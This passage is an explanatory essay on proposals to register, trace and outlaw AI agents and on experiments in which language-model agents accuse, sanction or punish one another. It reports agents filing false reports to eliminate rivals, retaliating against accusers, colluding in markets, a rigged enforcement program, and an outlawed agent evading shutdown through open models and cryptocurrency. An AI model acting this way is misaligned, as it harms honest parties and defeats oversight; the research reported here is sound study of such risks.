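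Hadfield and Koh see difficulties with suing the owner, the obvious alternative to outlawing the agent. The law seldom holds people responsible for events they could not foresee or prevent. It also usually holds people liable for what others do on their behalf only if those others had, or appeared to have, the authority to do it. It is hard to say what authority an AI agent has if its owner has told it only to make a million dollars.

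Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because owners die or hide. They expect ownerless agents to become common but give no figures. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, by contrast, think existing laws on liability, property and companies might be enough to hold somebody accountable, and warn that owners could use legal personhood to shift blame onto their agents. The disagreement depends largely on how many agents will have no traceable owner. If only a few will, improving the tracing of owners makes more sense than building a system of outlawry.

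Leibo and colleagues also expect the companies that run the leading models to turn outlaws away. These companies are few and easy to identify, which makes them useful gatekeepers. But some developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and an outlawed agent could use one. If banks froze its accounts, it might turn to cryptocurrency. Refusal by other agents would matter most in these cases, where no company or state could simply switch the agent off.

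### What exists in late 2026

Most of this infrastructure has only been proposed. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that many technical standards for agents were in development, but that the infrastructure to identify, track and control agents was still missing. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) described the EU's registration rule for providers of certain high-risk AI systems as a first step towards registering agents. Hadfield noted in February that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI, while China registered algorithms and chatbots.

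| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General registration of AI agents | Proposed |
| Tracing an agent to a person or company | Partly in use through ordinary logins and banks' identity checks, with shared standards for agents at an early stage |
| Deposits or surety bonds for each agent | Proposed |
| Companies that humans own and AI agents run | Bill before Argentina's Congress and a similar proposal in Delaware, as of August |
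| Cancelled registration followed by refusal of service from other agents | Proposed |

Gillian Hadfield, who developed the coordination model with Weingast, is also an author of several of these proposals. The proposals' agreement with the model is therefore not independent evidence that the model applies to AI agents.

### People whose help nobody needs

Rules that AI agents enforce might do little for people who have no agents. This is an inference from Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which a public standard has to protect only those whose refusal to deal is needed to deter a wrongdoer. Nobody has yet observed this effect in a market of AI agents.

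Suppose agents acting for landlords and large letting companies agree to boycott any agent that breaks a contract with one of them. They might shun an agent that cancelled a block booking but still deal with one that unfairly kept tenants' deposits. A tenant without an agent could complain, but the boycott would work just as well without the tenant's help. The landlords would not need to change the rule unless they sometimes depended on tenants to punish one another's agents.

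Automation could weaken this protection further. A medieval authority that relied on private parties to punish offenders had to keep them willing, which gave the punishers some influence over the rules. A company that can build the boycott into its agents doesn't need that consent, even from the agents' users.

A legislature could avoid this by writing the rules itself and making harm to anyone grounds for cancelling a registration. Hadfield's version allows this because an agent could lose its registration for breaking the law, not only for cheating a trading partner. The tenant would then depend on the state to enforce the rule when the victims were poor.

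## Experiments in which AI agents report and punish one another

Outlawry for AI agents is still a proposal, but researchers have begun to test what agents do when they can accuse one another or pay to punish one another. In the most detailed study of accusations, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put language-model agents into simulated competitions where any agent could report a rival for breaking the rules.

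A platform handled the reports and removed the agents it judged guilty, so no agent had to punish another. The study therefore tests private accusation, like that of Athens's volunteer prosecutors, but not private punishment, such as an Icelander's pursuit of an outlaw or a merchant's refusal to trade.

### Three competitions

In the first competition, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on social media. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things. In the second competition, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules for this competition come from OpenAI's policies.

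In the third competition, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can take up to 100 fish a round. The stock regrows, but if it falls below 100, the fishery closes for everyone. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Ye and Steinhardt ran each condition with eight random seeds, and each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Every agent read the rules at the start. In each round, an agent could report each rival once, giving a written reason. A removed agent earned nothing more. The remaining agents learned who had been removed, but not who had reported whom.

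Half of the agents were bad actors, which the researchers created in two ways. They finetuned some (trained them further) on bad advice and insecure code. This material was unrelated to the competitions, but earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The others had ordinary training and a prompt to win at all costs. Two stronger versions of the prompt also encouraged them to misuse reports, one indirectly and one openly. Each competition had one finetuned and three prompted versions, for a total of 12 conditions.

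### False reports against competitors

Under the simplest rule, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The finetuned bad agents soon exploited this rule in the advertising and chatbot competitions, where their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the finetuned agents to exploit the rule. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, but no good agent did.

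The same finetuned agents reported mostly real offenders in the fishing competition. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this also served the agents' interests. An advertiser gains when any rival leaves, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from removing whoever takes too many fish. The prompted agents were less discriminating. Even when told only to win aggressively, they filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

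The agents' instructions may have increased the number of reports in the chatbot competition. Agents rarely thought about reporting in trial runs, so the researchers told all of them to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. This doesn't explain why bad agents made more false accusations than good agents, since both received the same instructions. This difference also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different model.

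### Five rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt scored five rules on how well each removed rule-breakers while sparing innocent agents. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | What the platform does with a report | Scores across the 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused | 0.74 to 3.14 |
| Checked | Has a small language model review the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent if the model confirms the violation | 0.92 to 5.07 |
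| Backfire | Checks in the same way, but removes the accuser if the model rejects the report | 0.72 to 6.83 |
| RepVote | Weighs reports by the accusers' past accuracy, and checks only when the total weight is high enough | 1.25 to 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Works like RepVote, but lowers an accuser's reputation more for each further false report | 1.77 to 4.47 |

Under RepVote, an agent's reputation ρ is:

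ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checking model has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a new agent a reputation of 2/3. When several agents report the same rival, the platform adds up their reputations and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs support from others.

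EscRepVote changes the part of the formula that counts false reports:

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

The penalty factor k is normally 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent with two valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 4/7, or about 0.57, under RepVote and 4/14, or about 0.29, under EscRepVote. Two such agents could trigger a check together under RepVote, but EscRepVote would require three.

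The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from using true reports to offset false ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its starting reputation forever, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false. Under EscRepVote, only nine of the 300 could be false. These figures assume that the checking model makes no mistakes, and they do not cover agents that coordinate their accusations.

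### What happened to the accusers

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, though it was seldom first, and its results were never close to those of random removal. It also used less computing on checks than the Checked rule in eight conditions, because the platform ignored many reports from unreliable accusers.

Backfire was much less consistent. In the chatbot competition, it scored 6.83 when prompts openly told the bad agents to misuse reports, but only 0.72, worse than chance, when the bad agents were finetuned. Backfire works best when bad agents make many false accusations, because those accusations get them removed. But it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose correct reports the checking model wrongly rejects.

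Unlike the one-fifth rule in Athens, Backfire makes no allowance for reasonable mistakes by accusers. The checking model can return a score of 0.5 when it is unsure, but a report counts as valid only if the score is 1, so an accuser may lose its place over a doubtful case. This penalty is also harsher than the Athenian fine and ban on bringing further public cases. EscRepVote is closer to that ban, since a false accuser loses influence over later accusations but can keep competing.

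The scores depend on another language model, which judged after each run who had actually broken the rules. It agreed with a more capable judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations. Some of the "innocent" agents that the platform removed may therefore have been guilty.

### Penalties that did not deter

A proven accusation may not change the offender's behaviour. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. All ten ran on a version of Grok, because Grok agents had been the most violent in another company's earlier simulation. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the program running the town automatically sanctioned the culprit if a report was proven.

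In one experiment the researchers varied how certain proof was. In one version, the chance of proving a crime matched how often Australian police take action on similar crimes, such as 30% for a punch. In another, a signed record of every action proved every report of a real crime. The table shows totals from five runs of each version.

| Version | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Proven reports |
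|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 0 |
| Uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 |

One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its character description told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than something to avoid. The other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was more certain, which is consistent with deterrence. But with so few proven reports, the difference could be due to chance.

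Agents could report crimes only at the police station in that experiment. In the next one they could report from anywhere, and the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Culprits also retaliated against their accusers, committing 61 crimes against them in the first experiment, including 25 in a single run.

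Agents do respond to some penalties. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), agents acting as merchants invented product qualities, such as "organic", when lying carried no penalty. They did this much less once a reputation penalty based on customer complaints reduced their sales. The penalty worked because the merchants were trying to make sales. Anchor's instructions, however, inclined it toward conflict, and the town's sanctions did not change that.

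Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a dishonest judge. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the central program. When that organisation cheated, the program let through 71 crimes by the organisation's agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents.

In the law merchant model, merchants refuse to pay a judge who extorts them. The agents in the town, by contrast, kept reporting crimes to a host that ignored their reports, and none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. In ten runs, a record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. It blocked forbidden actions before they took effect, so nobody had to be punished. The researchers had designed this system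 themselves, and the agents had no means of attacking it, though the researchers registered their plans in advance and published every run.

### Agents that pay to punish

Other experiments let agents punish at their own expense. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a game that economists had used with people. Seven agents play for 15 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the members share it equally. If everyone joins the same fund, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token put in, so each agent earns more by keeping its tokens and taking a share of what the others contribute.

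Before contributing, each agent also chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Members of the first group receive 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either raises another member's earnings by one token or reduces them by three. The table compares the people in the original experiment with three of the models.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
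|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People mostly punished, while every model the researchers tested gave more rewards than punishments. Agents running on Llama cooperated about as much as people did and almost never punished anyone. They met hardly any cheats, so this is only weak evidence that they would not have punished one. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, usually avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. All of these models are now old. The game also gave agents new labels every round, so they could not recognise repeat offenders.

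In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, another older model, and found that punishment reduced cooperation. The option to punish lowered the agents' contributions in the last round by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas among people it raises them by about 12 tokens out of 20. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the members who had contributed most, while the largest size tended to punish those who had contributed least.

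Teo treats the finding about agents' choice of targets as tentative because it changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer. A public verdict naming the wrongdoer might help agents choose the right target, but neither game had one.

Agents may also be slow to think of punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote rules for their own communities in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, but the simulation or an overseer would impose all of them. None of their rules involved an agent giving something up to punish another. The paper compares discussion with an evolutionary search for rules, which did produce such a rule.

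*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several institutions in one market. Eighteen agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Separate versions of the market gave the agents a public reputation score, the power to sanction cheats at their own expense, a court that heard complaints, or a neutral mediator to whom they could hand a trade.

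The mediator did best as Ng and Shen added up to 16 agents programmed to cause trouble, because it could carry out both sides of a trade itself, which left less to punish. Even the most effective attack they developed against it reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3%. They tested each institution separately, so agents could not use a court's ruling to decide whom to sanction at their own expense.

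### Whether a visible rule improves punishment

Hadfield and Weingast's coordination model predicts that a public classification will help ordinary people punish together. An earlier experiment, *Altared Environments*, comes closest to testing this among artificial agents, though its agents are simple programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Eating earns points and planting does not, so each agent has an incentive to eat what others have planted. An agent can also "zap" another, which costs the target 10 points.

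The researchers compared three versions:

- With free sanctioning, there was no rule about whom to zap, and zapping cost the punisher nothing.
- With a hidden rule, an agent gained 10 points for zapping one that had not planted red berries and lost 10 for zapping one that had. Nothing in the game showed the rule.
- With an "altar", the points were the same, but a square in the middle of the map displayed a red berry. An agent that stepped on it remembered what it had seen.

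Agents with the altar earned the most from berries. Red berries became dominant in both versions with a rule, but no colour became dominant under free sanctioning. Correct punishments kept increasing during training only with the altar. When the rule was hidden, agents largely stopped punishing, and some kept eating without planting.

This supports the idea that a visible rule improves punishment, but the game rewarded agents for punishing correctly, whereas the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model give up profit to punish. The altar also showed red throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the agents would follow a new ruling.

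A more recent paper, *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested Pierucci and colleagues' system of public rules and automatic penalties on pairs of simulated firms that could divide a market between them at customers' expense. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% with the full system. A written ban without penalties brought no reliable improvement, which shows that the ban needed enforcement. Because a central program imposed the penalties, the experiment does not show that the firms could have enforced the ban themselves.

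Two older projects tried to build agents to take part in private enforcement. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes agents that see every sanction in their group and use them to learn what the group disapproves of. The design assumes that agents want to disapprove of the same things as their group, so it cannot explain why they would take on the burden of punishing. *Normative Modules* (2024) addresses how people settle on one standard among several, a question that Hadfield and Weingast left open. Its agents learn which institution's classifications their group treats as authoritative.

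### Untested conditions

None of these experiments tests whether language-model agents will punish at their own expense after a public verdict. A direct test could use a market of twenty agents in which one takes payment and delivers nothing. In one version, the others would hear only the victim's complaint. In a second, a court would publish a ruling, and in a third, two courts would issue conflicting rulings. Each agent that refused to trade with the accused would lose some profit, and the researchers could count how many refused.

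Disagreement about what counts as cheating is central to the coordination model, but it is also largely untested. Most of these experiments use copies of a single model in each run, and the copies are likely to interpret a rule in much the same way. Agents built by different companies for clients with different needs might interpret it differently.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest further variations, including temporary suspensions, small rewards for accurate reports and compulsory reviews of randomly chosen rivals. In their simulations, removed agents never returned under new names, and no new agents arrived. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test direct attacks on the model that checks reports.

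It is also unclear how a penalty on an agent should affect its copies. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated three ways of treating a copy: as an independent supplier, as extra capacity licensed from the original's owner, or as a successor that inherits some of the original's obligations. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not show who would be held responsible for a failure.
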